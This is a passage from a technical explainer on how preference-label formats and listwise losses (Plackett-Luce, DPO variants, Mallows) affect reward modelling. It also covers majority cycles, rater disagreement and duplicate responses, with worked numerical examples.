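| Result of the two formats | Humans | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% | 14% |
| Tie in both | 13% | 28% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

When human ratings and choices both produced a winner, it was the same one 66 per cent of the time. That is still low, but people also disagree with one another within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. By the same rule, human ratings and choices agreed 63 per cent of the time, so changing the format altered the answers about as much as changing the annotator did.

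The format of the test labels affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. When people compared the picks directly with a reference model's responses, the win rate rose by 11.2 percentage points with the model trained on choices and 5.3 points with the one trained on ratings. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the choice-trained model and 5.0 with the ratings-trained one. A reward model trained on rankings may likewise look better when the test labels come from rankings, so a fair test should include direct choices.

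Another weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their ratings at either extreme ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Rankings derived from paired comparisons were closer to the group's consensus than rankings derived from ratings. A habit of rating harshly does not affect the ranking if the same person judges all the items.

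### Time, ties and long lists

Reading takes much of a rater's time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long responses. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked brought the total to only 455 seconds. If all 419 seconds went to reading, a rater could read nine such responses in 31 minutes, and ranking them could yield 36 labels. Collecting those labels one at a time would take just over four hours. This overstates the saving, because ranking nine responses also takes time. All 36 labels would also concern one prompt, whereas 31 minutes of separate comparisons would cover four or five prompts.

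Instructions on ties vary. InstructGPT's labelers could tie responses of similar quality, and the interface encouraged them to, but the developers dropped tied pairs before training. A ranking of A first, B and C tied, and D last therefore gives five labels instead of six. For Cohere's multilingual project, the instructions in *Aya Model* (2024) tell annotators to use ties "sparingly". Discouraging ties produces more labels, but some of them will be guesses. Annotators who tie often aren't necessarily being more careful, though. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, those who used ties most agreed least with the consensus.

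A ranking that allows ties still imposes transitivity. A rater may have no preference between A and B, or between B and C, but clearly prefer A to C. Separate comparisons can record all three judgments. In a ranking, tying A with B and B with C also ties A with C, so the rater has to misreport at least one pair.

Long lists are harder to rank reliably. An article in Quirk's, a market-research magazine, describes this as a persistent problem that grew worse as telephone and web surveys replaced face-to-face interviews. Hevner's participants ranked 20 items, but each was a single handwritten phrase that they could lay out on a table and rearrange. Nine long responses don't fit in view at once, and a tired rater may stop rereading the ones in the middle. Comparing separate pairs is also tiring, so Hevner varied the order of the pages to keep fatigue from always affecting the same comparisons.

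A partial ranking asks for less. The rater might pick only the best response, or the best and the worst, and leave the rest unordered:

| What the rater supplies | Labels from 4 responses | Labels from 9 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 3 | 8 |
| Best and worst | 5 | 15 |
| Top three in order | 6 | 21 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 36 |

If a rater picks only the best and worst of nine responses, the 21 pairs among the other seven get no label. These pairs probably include many of the closest calls, where a forced order would be least reliable and where random error produces most cycles. A developer who wants to measure a rater's consistency therefore has to ask about those pairs separately.

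## Listwise training objectives and what they assume

A listwise objective computes one loss from a whole ranking, without splitting it into pairs. If raters behave as the objective assumes, it gives somewhat more accurate scores than splitting the same rankings into pairs would. It doesn't make cycles easier to represent, because every objective described below gives each response a single score.

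### Choosing the best, then the next best

Most listwise objectives come from the Plackett-Luce model, which Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe as a series of choices from the top down. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and continues until only one is left. If response i has score r_i, call e^(r_i) its strength. At each step,

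P(pick i) = strength of i / total strength of the remaining responses

Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The rater puts A first with probability 4/7, then picks B over C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.38.

If the ranking is split into pairs, Bradley-Terry gives A over B a probability of 2/3, B over C 2/3 and A over C 4/5. The split loss multiplies them as if they were independent, which gives 16/45, or about 0.36. The two models also differ on the other outcomes:

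| Outcome | Plackett-Luce | Three independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 38.1% | 35.6% |
| B, A, C | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| A, C, B | 19.0% | 17.8% |
| C, A, B | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| B, C, A | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| C, B, A | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Either cycle | 0% | 17.8% |

The split loss assigns a total probability of 8/45, about 18 per cent, to cycles, which no ranking can produce. Its probabilities for individual pairs are still correct. In the Plackett-Luce column, the probabilities of the three rankings with A above B add up to 2/3 (66.7 per cent), which is also the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair, and the other two pairs match too.

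The same kind of noise can produce both columns. Suppose the rater's impression of each response is its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. If the rater forms one impression of each response and sorts the responses by those impressions, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. If the rater forms new impressions for every pair, the labels are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they sometimes form cycles.

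Plackett-Luce also assumes that raters rank from the top down, picking the best remaining response each time. If they instead picked the worst remaining response each time, with probability proportional to 1/strength, the probabilities of the rankings B, A, C and A, C, B would swap, but the pairwise probabilities would stay the same.

### How much accuracy splitting costs

InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares that method with a joint fit, which maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the complete rankings. The paper assumes that raters follow Plackett-Luce and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true reward as rankings accumulate, and the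 joint fit has the smaller variance in the limit.

For a limited number of rankings, however, their guarantees favor splitting each ranking into pairs over fitting it jointly. The bound on the joint fit's error contains a factor of K², where K is the number of responses per ranking, and the bound for split pairs does not. Zhu and colleagues think the extra factor probably comes from a loose proof. In their simulation, they drew three-dimensional features and reward weights at random and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The joint fit had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine responses.

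Neither the proof nor the simulation gives a simple figure for the advantage, but one is easy to calculate when all responses are equally good and each has its own score. With H_K = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K, the variance after splitting, divided by the variance of the joint fit, is

4(K + 1)(K − H_K) / (3K(K − 1))

This ratio gives the number of extra rankings that a developer needs to make up for splitting:

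| Responses per ranking | Extra rankings needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 9 | 14% |
| Very many | 33% |

If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, splitting rankings into pairs makes the estimated score difference about 1 per cent less precise between A and B, and 8 per cent less precise between B and C. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) similarly concludes that splitting complete rankings performs about as well as fitting them jointly.

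Splitting a ranking into pairwise labels makes the scores look more precise than they are, because labels from the same ranking are not independent. If the K responses in each ranking are equally good, the true variance of the scores is (K + 1)/3 times the variance calculated by treating the labels as independent. For a ranking of nine responses, which gives 36 labels, the true variance is about 3.3 times the calculated one.

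A developer could avoid this dependence by using only pairs that have no response in common. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) studies both this approach and treating all pairs as if they were independent. Nine responses give at most four non-overlapping pairs. When the responses are equally good, using four of these, chosen at random, takes 2.7 times as many rankings to reach the same accuracy as using all 36 pairs, so keeping the dependent labels is usually better.

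The advantage of the joint fit depends on raters following the Plackett-Luce model. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting those makes each response's predicted average rank equal its observed average rank. The joint fit doesn't do this, so the two methods can converge to different scores when raters don't follow the model.

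Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is evenly split, so fitting the pairs gives three equal scores. The joint fit puts B first, although no rater did, and predicts that B beats each of the others 59 per cent of the time. If all scores were equal, B would win the first choice a third of the time and the second choice, between the two remaining responses, half the time. In these rankings, B never wins the first choice and always wins the second. Its surplus of one half in the second choice is larger than its deficit of one third in the first, so the joint fit raises its score.

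### Which pairs to keep

Some ways of splitting rankings into pairs give the wrong scores however many rankings a developer collects. Statisticians call a method consistent if its estimates converge to the true values as the data grows. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that, under Plackett-Luce, using all pairs is consistent, while using only neighbouring pairs is consistent only if all the responses are equally good.

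Their test is to look at the rankings in which a given pair of responses would end up in the data. Among these, the odds that one ranks above the other must equal the ratio of their strengths. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the odds are:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| The best against each of the others | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
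| Neighbours only | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| The best against the worst only | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8.00 |

The first two rows are correct. Keeping only neighbours makes the responses look too similar, because it leaves out the rankings that place them far apart. Keeping only the best and the worst exaggerates the differences, so that A appears to beat C 89 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80 per cent.

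This last method is common. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that researchers in many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and lowest. The order is still correct, but the differences between scores are too large.

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives the exact rule for which pairs to use under Plackett-Luce. A developer who compares a response with one ranked below it must compare it with every response ranked below it and weight those pairs equally. The weight can differ between positions in the ranking. If the noise in raters' impressions is Gaussian instead, the only consistent choice is to use all pairs with equal weight, with a pairwise formula that matches this noise. InstructGPT's splitting followed both rules on which pairs to use, but its Bradley-Terry formula matches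 only the Gumbel noise.

Partial rankings can break the rule. If a rater picks A as the best of four responses and D as the worst, and leaves B and C unordered, the choice implies five labels. The three that involve A are safe to use. The other two, B over D and C over D, break the rule because the second-place response is compared with the fourth but not with the third. With nine responses, the same kind of choice implies 15 labels, and only 8 are safe.

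Khetan and Oh point out that giving equal weight to all the labels from a partial ranking can leave an error that remains even with unlimited data. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all complete rankings that fit the partial one. If only the best and worst of nine items are known, there are 5,040 such rankings.

InstructGPT's developers may have had the same problem when they dropped tied pairs, because dropping a tie between B and C leaves the same five labels. The proofs don't cover this case exactly. They assume that the developer decides in advance which positions to leave unordered, but InstructGPT's raters chose where to put ties.

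### Listwise losses without a reward model

Many recent methods train the language model on preference labels directly, without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023. It gives each response a score based on how much more likely the response has become during training:

g = β log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the language model now produces the response to the prompt, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss:

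loss = −log σ(g_chosen − g_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This works because, for a language model that has been trained optimally with the drift penalty, g differs from the reward only by an amount that is the same for all responses to a prompt. That amount cancels when the loss compares two of them. It also cancels in every step of Plackett-Luce, as Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. If g_1 is the score of the top-ranked response and g_K that of the last, the listwise version, PL-DPO, is

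loss = −Σ log[e^(g_i) / (e^(g_i) + ... + e^(g_K))], summed over i = 1 to K − 1

For the ranking A, B, C with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the first choice adds 0.56 to the loss and the second adds 0.41, for a total of 0.97. A training step pushes the scores of A, B and C by +0.43, +0.05 and −0.48. The split loss, summed over the three pairs, pushes them by +0.53, 0 and −0.53, which is nearly the same direction.

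Tang and Feng also give a version that keeps only the first k terms of the sum, for raters who rank only their top k responses. With k = 1, the rater picks only the best response.

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), an earlier method, uses the same sum but scores each response by its average log-probability per token. It needs no reference model, and it adds a term that trains the language model to imitate the top-ranked response.

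RRHF, another early method, has the same score and the same extra term. But its ranking loss has no model of how raters choose. It adds up how far each pair is out of order:

loss = Σ max(0, s_j − s_i), over all pairs in which i ranks above j

where s is the average log-probability per token. A pair in the right order adds nothing, even if the two scores are almost equal. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, count RRHF among methods for ranked feedback, though each term in its loss compares only two responses.

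LiPO, short for Listwise Preference Optimization, also works with pairs but gives them different weights. Its main version is

loss = Σ Δ_ij log(1 + e^(g_j − g_i)), over all pairs in which i ranks above j

Δ_ij = |2^(ψ_i) − 2^(ψ_j)| × |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|

where ψ is the quality label of a response and τ is its current position when the responses are sorted by g. The weights come from research on search engines, where mistakes near the top of the results matter most. For the same difference in labels, a pair in positions one and two has 2.8 times the weight of a pair in positions two and three.

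If the labels depend on a response's place in the ranking, these weights don't satisfy Zhao and Xia's rule, so LiPO may not recover the true scores even when raters follow Plackett-Luce. This may not matter to a developer who mainly wants the best responses ranked at the top.

### Contrasting groups of responses

A set-level objective needs only a group of better responses and a group of worse ones. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) compares their total strengths:

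loss = −log[(sum of e^g over the better group) / (sum of e^g over all responses)]

Another version gives extra weight to responses whose ratings are far from the average. With one response in each group, the basic loss is the same as DPO's.

Suppose A and B are in the better group and C is in the worse one. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −log(6/7), or 0.15. It would be the same if A had a strength of 5.9 and B had 0.1, although B would then score below C. The loss depends only on each group's total strength, so one very strong response can make up for a weak one in the same group.

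Under Plackett-Luce, 6/7 is the probability that the rater's first pick comes from the better group. The labels place both A and B above C, which is a stronger condition. Its probability is only 61 per cent, the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put C last. A developer who wants the loss to reflect the full label could use this probability instead.

Haldar and colleagues extend the idea of contrasting groups to complete rankings. Their method, f-RPO, trains the language model to distinguish responses drawn mostly from high ranks from responses drawn mostly from low ranks. One version of the loss is

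loss = ½ Σ w_i [−σ(g_i) + Σ q_ij σ(g_j)]

The outer sum runs over i = 1 to K − 1, and the inner sum runs over every response j ranked below i. The weights w_i are proportional to K − i, and the weights q_ij to j − i. Each set of weights adds up to 1. For three responses, this simplifies to

loss = ½ [−(6/9) σ(g_1) − (1/9) σ(g_2) + (7/9) σ(g_3)]

Training therefore raises the top score, lowers the bottom one and slightly raises the middle one. Another version replaces −σ(g_i) with e^(−g_i) and σ(g_j) with g_j, and drops the factor of ½. Adding the same amount to every score changes the loss in both versions, but not the Plackett-Luce loss, which depends only on differences between scores.

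### One central ranking with errors

Mallows models start from a central ranking instead of scores. A ranking at distance d from the centre has a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller φ is, the more closely raters follow the central ranking.

Tang and Feng use a distance that counts neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and gives more weight to those near the top. Counting pairs gives whole numbers, which are hard to train on, so they replace each count with the smooth function σ. For a complete ranking, their loss is

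loss = −log φ × Σ (K − i) σ(g_(i+1) − g_i), summed over i = 1 to K − 1

The loss uses only neighbouring pairs. This follows from its model of how raters make errors, but would be a mistake under Plackett-Luce. With three responses, the top pair has weight 2 and the bottom pair weight 1.

When raters rank only their top k responses, the sum stops at i = k − 1, and the loss adds a term σ(g_j − g_k) for each unranked response j. In both cases φ can vary by prompt, so prompts with more reliable rankings get more weight.

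A pair in the wrong order adds at most its weight times −log φ to the loss, because σ never exceeds 1. The Plackett-Luce loss has no such limit, so a single badly wrong ranking can affect it much more.

### Allowing for wrong rankings

Wu and colleagues keep the Plackett-Luce loss but allow for the possibility that the observed ranking is wrong, for example because two responses were nearly tied. They imagine an adversary who can replace the label with any other ranking with probability ρ, and train against the worst case:

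loss = (1 − ρ) × PL-DPO loss for the observed ranking + ρ × largest PL-DPO loss for any ranking

Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest loss is always the one that sorts the current scores from lowest to highest, so a single sort is enough to find the largest loss without checking every possible ranking.

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the worst ranking is C, B, A, which has a loss of 3.04. If the rater submitted A, B, C and ρ is 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 3.04 = 1.17.

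The second term grows as the scores move apart, so it discourages overconfidence. With two responses and ρ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the preferred response is 90 per cent, even if every rater agrees. The term protects against mistakes in the ranking, but not against cases where no ranking is right, because the adversary can only choose labels that are rankings.

### What happens to a majority cycle

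All these methods assume that one order underlies the labels. Tang and Feng require a single real-valued reward for each response, even in their Mallows version. Haldar and colleagues prove that f-RPO preserves the true order of the responses, but they assume that each response has a fixed utility and that responses are ranked by it. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives so that rankings of small batches fit into one overall order.

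In the earlier example, three equal groups of raters submit the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which produce a majority cycle. Plackett-Luce fits these rankings best with three equal scores, just as Bradley-Terry does with the pairs. It then gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6, including the three that nobody submitted. The average loss is log 6 = 1.79, whereas a model that gave each submitted ranking a probability of 1/3 would have a loss of log 3 = 1.10.

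The Mallows loss hides the cycle in a different way. It averages 1.5 × (−log φ) when the scores are equal, and approaches 1.0 × (−log φ) as the scores move far apart in any of the three submitted orders. All three orders give the same loss, so the result depends on where training starts.

To represent the cycle, a developer has to change the model that compares responses, as in the General Preference Model and the hybrid described earlier. Splitting the rankings into pairs is useful here, because those models train on pairs and the pairs from these three rankings still show all three majorities.

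## What rankings leave unsolved: disagreement and the choice of list

Asking for a ranking removes cycles from one rater's labels, but raters can still disagree with each other in ways that make the majority's preferences form a cycle. Longer lists can help developers detect disagreement, but they also make a response's score depend on which other responses are in the list.

### Majority cycles among consistent raters

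Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every rater has a strict ranking of all n responses.
- There are at least three raters, and their number stays fixed as n grows.
- The raters draw their rankings independently from one Plackett-Luce model, which the paper calls the Luce model.
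- The strengths in that model stay between two fixed positive limits, so no response is ever overwhelmingly better than another.

The chance of a majority cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive numbers that depend on the number of raters and the two limits.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, then under Plackett-Luce a rater's ordering of one group is independent of their ordering of another, so each group has an independent chance of containing a cycle. With three raters and equally strong responses, that chance is the 5.6 per cent given earlier. Nine responses therefore produce a cycle at least 16 per cent of the time, 30 responses at least 44 per cent, and 300 responses at least 99.7 per cent. The true figures are higher because responses from different groups can also form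 cycles. Unequal strengths make cycles rarer. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a majority cycle 2.5 per cent of the time.

The theorem doesn't support Liu and colleagues' broad conclusion that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences and that developers should model pairwise preferences directly. In a Plackett-Luce model, most of the population prefers the stronger of any two responses, so the population has no majority cycle and one score per response describes it perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people about many responses. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle falls towards zero as more people rank the same three responses.

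A lasting majority cycle needs a different kind of population, such as the three equal groups of raters described earlier. When Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6 per cent of the resulting populations had a majority cycle.

Real raters may produce fewer cycles than these calculations suggest, because they share many preferences. Most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Their disagreements may also follow a pattern that prevents cycles. If raters disagree only about the ideal length of a response, and each ranks responses by how close they are to that rater's ideal, an odd number of raters can't produce a majority cycle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cycles in real data, but they don't report how often cycles occur among raters of model responses.

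A cycle also does less harm if it leaves out the best response. In one of the paper's examples, A, B and C form a cycle, but D beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote. Bradley-Terry training with equal numbers of labels per pair would put D first, since D also has the highest average win rate. But a response that beats all the others becomes less likely as lists grow. Under the theorem's assumptions, the chance that three raters have one falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so it halves when n quadruples.

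### One reward for many rankings

Fitting one reward to conflicting rankings can go wrong even when the majority's preferences are transitive. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two requirements from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one response to another, the reward must rank it higher.
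- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's preferences form a ranking that the reward model is able to produce, the reward must produce that ranking.

They assume the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both requirements, even if every rater submits a complete ranking and every pair counts equally. The same is true of a broad class of other convex pairwise losses.

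The example below adapts their proof. Three quarters of the raters submit one ranking and the rest submit the other.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Place for 75% of raters | Place for 25% of raters | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 1.51 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2 | 5 | 1.44 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 4 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |
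| F | −0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.07 |

Every rater prefers F to E, but F gets the lower score because it has slightly less of feature 1, which has a best-fitting weight of 0.71, compared with 0.08 for feature 2. These weights mostly reflect the large differences between responses. Weights of 1 and 4 would have reproduced the majority's ranking exactly, so the fit violates both requirements.

The theorem covers only pairwise losses, but switching to the Plackett-Luce loss doesn't solve the problem. That loss also puts F below E if A is similar enough to B, C to D, and E to F.

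These failures depend on the limited features. If every response can have its own score, Bradley-Terry training ranks by the Borda count, which always respects unanimous preferences but can still contradict the majority. The theorem shows only that mistakes like the one with F can happen, and they may be rare in real reward models because those learn thousands of features.

The remedy mentioned earlier, a majority vote on each pair before training, can satisfy the second requirement. But Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the winner of each vote can violate the first, because it ignores the size of the majority. Their alternative, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both. It considers only rankings that the features can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. Within those limits, it fills the ranking from the top with the responses that beat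 the most opponents.

### What lists reveal about groups of raters

Suppose half of the raters give A, B and C strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the other half give them strengths of 1, 2 and 4. If each person labels one pair, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. But if each person picks the best of the three, A and C each get 36 per cent of the choices and B gets 29 per cent. Without preferences, each would get 33 per cent, so B's lower share shows that the raters disagree.

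*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one anonymous pairwise label per person can't identify the distribution of raters' preferences, however many people take part. For choices among three or more options, the paper relies on a theorem that Fox, Kim and colleagues proved for consumer choices in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (2011).

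The difference comes from the shape of the choice formula. Let u be the amount by which one response outscores its alternatives for a particular rater, and suppose the alternatives have equal scores. For small u, the chance of choosing that response is

- 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 + ... with one alternative
- 1/3 + 2u/9 + u²/27 − ... with two alternatives

Averaging over raters replaces each power of u with its average. The first formula has no u² term, so we can recover the average of u from pairs but not the average of u², which we need to measure how much raters differ. With two alternatives, every power appears, and the averages of all the powers determine the distribution of u unless extreme preferences are too common.

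The theorem also requires that the reward be a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, and that the responses a person sees not depend on that person's preferences. It assumes an unlimited number of raters.

A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can detect disagreement without lists. In the example above, a person who compares A and B twice gives the same answer 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone without a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers such repeated labels and the option to abstain. It argues that a better estimation method can't recover the information that anonymous forced choices leave out.

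Three responses are not always enough. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study groups of raters without using features, so each group has its own separate score for every response. Their method of proof gives these two populations:

| Population | Share of raters | Chance of ranking A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
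| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| | 30% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Raters in both populations rank A first 52 per cent of the time, second 29 per cent and third 19 per cent, and each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other. Yet both groups in population 1 like A best, while a fifth of the raters in population 2 like it least. Even with unlimited rankings of these three responses, we can't tell whether that minority exists.

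Rankings of four responses are enough to identify two groups. Zhao and Xia also prove that identifying k groups requires lists of at least 2k responses, which extends a result for complete rankings in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). InstructGPT's longest lists had nine responses, so they could identify at most four groups in this way. Fox and colleagues' theorem requires only three options because features let a developer combine evidence from many different lists.

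Chidambaram and colleagues use a method called EM-DPO to find the groups and train a language model for each. It repeats two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each rater belongs to each group, based on how well that group's model predicts the rater's choices.
2. Retrain each group's model on all the labels, weighted by those probabilities, and update the groups' sizes.

They tested it on simulated users with three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often the models predicted preferences correctly, with averages weighted by group size.

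| Training method | Personality 1 (30%) | Personality 2 (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Known personalities, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

With two options, looking for groups didn't improve average accuracy. With three, it improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, but not nearly to the level possible when the personalities were known. Some of the gain may have come from the extra information in a choice among three.

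Even a developer who knows the groups has to decide how to serve them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) recommends maximising the average reward across groups, but developers can't learn that average from anonymous preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues instead try to limit the loss to the worst-served group.

Another option is to show each user several responses. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that a suitably trained language model can offer k responses such that a random user likes at least one of them as much as any one rival response with probability k/(k+1). For three responses, this is 75 per cent. No method can guarantee more, because a rival model can choose responses in the same way. Sampling several responses from a model trained by Nash learning may not help, because they can all be the same majority favourite.

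### Dog, cat and feline

Plackett-Luce assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what else is in the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with this assumption using three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline".

Suppose half of the raters prefer dogs, and the other half prefer cats and don't care whether the response says "cat" or "feline". If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half of the choices. Adding "feline" splits the cat lovers' choices, so "dog" still gets half but "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" have changed from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to the three-way choices gives "dog" twice the strength of "cat". It predicts that "dog" wins 67 per cent of direct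 comparisons, although raters are evenly split.

Xu and colleagues tested whether this could mislead a real reward model. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. One training set had 800 pairs, with one response from each model. The other had 800 lists of four, with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

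GPT-4 also simulated the raters by picking the best response in each list. Its instructions favoured concise answers 30 per cent of the time and informative ones the other 70 per cent. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time in both training sets. Under IIA, a GPT-3.5 response that wins 30 per cent of direct comparisons should win only 12.5 per cent of the time against three GPT-4 responses.

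The reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the choices in 1,000 test pairs, and almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. The model trained on lists of four predicted less than half of them correctly, and usually scored the GPT-3.5 response higher. These results are averages over three training runs, but the experiment used a single prompt and simulated raters. The paper reports similar results for other prompts.

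### How many raters must prefer the duplicated response

The size of the distortion depends on what raters supply and how the developer uses it. Let p be the share of raters who prefer GPT-4's style. Suppose GPT-4's three responses are interchangeable, each with strength g, and the GPT-3.5 response has strength 1.

If raters pick only the best response, the fitted model must predict that they choose one of GPT-4's responses with probability p:

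3g / (3g + 1) = p, so g = p / (3(1 − p))

GPT-4's responses score higher only if g is above 1, which requires p above 75 per cent. When p is 70 per cent, g is 0.78 and the model predicts that a GPT-4 response wins 44 per cent of direct comparisons.

Complete rankings have the opposite bias. Raters who prefer GPT-4's style put its three responses first, in random order, and the others put the GPT-3.5 response first. The parts of the Plackett-Luce probabilities that depend on g are

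- g/(3g + 1) × g/(2g + 1) × g/(g + 1) for raters who prefer GPT-4's style
- 1/(3g + 1) for the others

To see which response scores higher, start with equal strengths and check whether raising g improves the fit. At g = 1, the average log-probability changes with log g at a rate of

3p − 3/4 − p(2/3 + 1/2) = 11p/6 − 3/4

This is positive if p is above 9/22, or about 41 per cent, so GPT-4's responses can score higher even when 55 per cent of raters prefer the GPT-3.5 response. This happens because a rater who ranks the GPT-3.5 response last passes it over in three successive choices, while a rater who ranks it first chooses it only once.

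Splitting complete rankings into pairs removes the bias. Every comparison between the two styles favours GPT-4 with probability p, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

| Labels and loss | Share needed for GPT-4's responses to score higher | Predicted win rate if 70% prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| Best response only, listwise loss | 75% | 44% |
| Best response only, split into pairs | 75% | 44% |
| Complete ranking, Plackett-Luce loss | 41% | 80% |
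| Complete ranking, split into pairs | 50% | 70% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a longer list into pairs might be more robust. The second row shows that this doesn't help if raters picked only the best response. A rater who picks the GPT-3.5 response produces three labels in its favour, but a rater who picks a GPT-4 response produces only one label against the GPT-3.5 response, because the other two labels compare GPT-4's responses with each other.

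Duplicates are likely when developers sample the lists from the language model being trained, because its most common answers will appear several times. In the paper's simulation, 60 per cent of raters prefer one type of response, and the language model produces that type 80 per cent of the time. With four responses per list, the preferred type makes up 66 per cent of the responses in lists that contain both types. Raters choose it only 60 per cent of the time, so the reward model gives it a lower score than the other type. Training then pushes the language model towards the responses that most raters like less.

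### Removing duplicates and modelling rater types

The most direct remedy is to remove near-duplicates before raters see the list. If one response of each style remains, the threshold is 50 per cent for every method in the table. If two GPT-4 responses remain, it is 67 per cent when raters pick only the best response and 44 per cent when the developer fits complete rankings with Plackett-Luce. Deciding which responses are equivalent is difficult, because two answers may differ by a single word that makes one of them false. A filter based on similar wording could therefore remove an important comparison.

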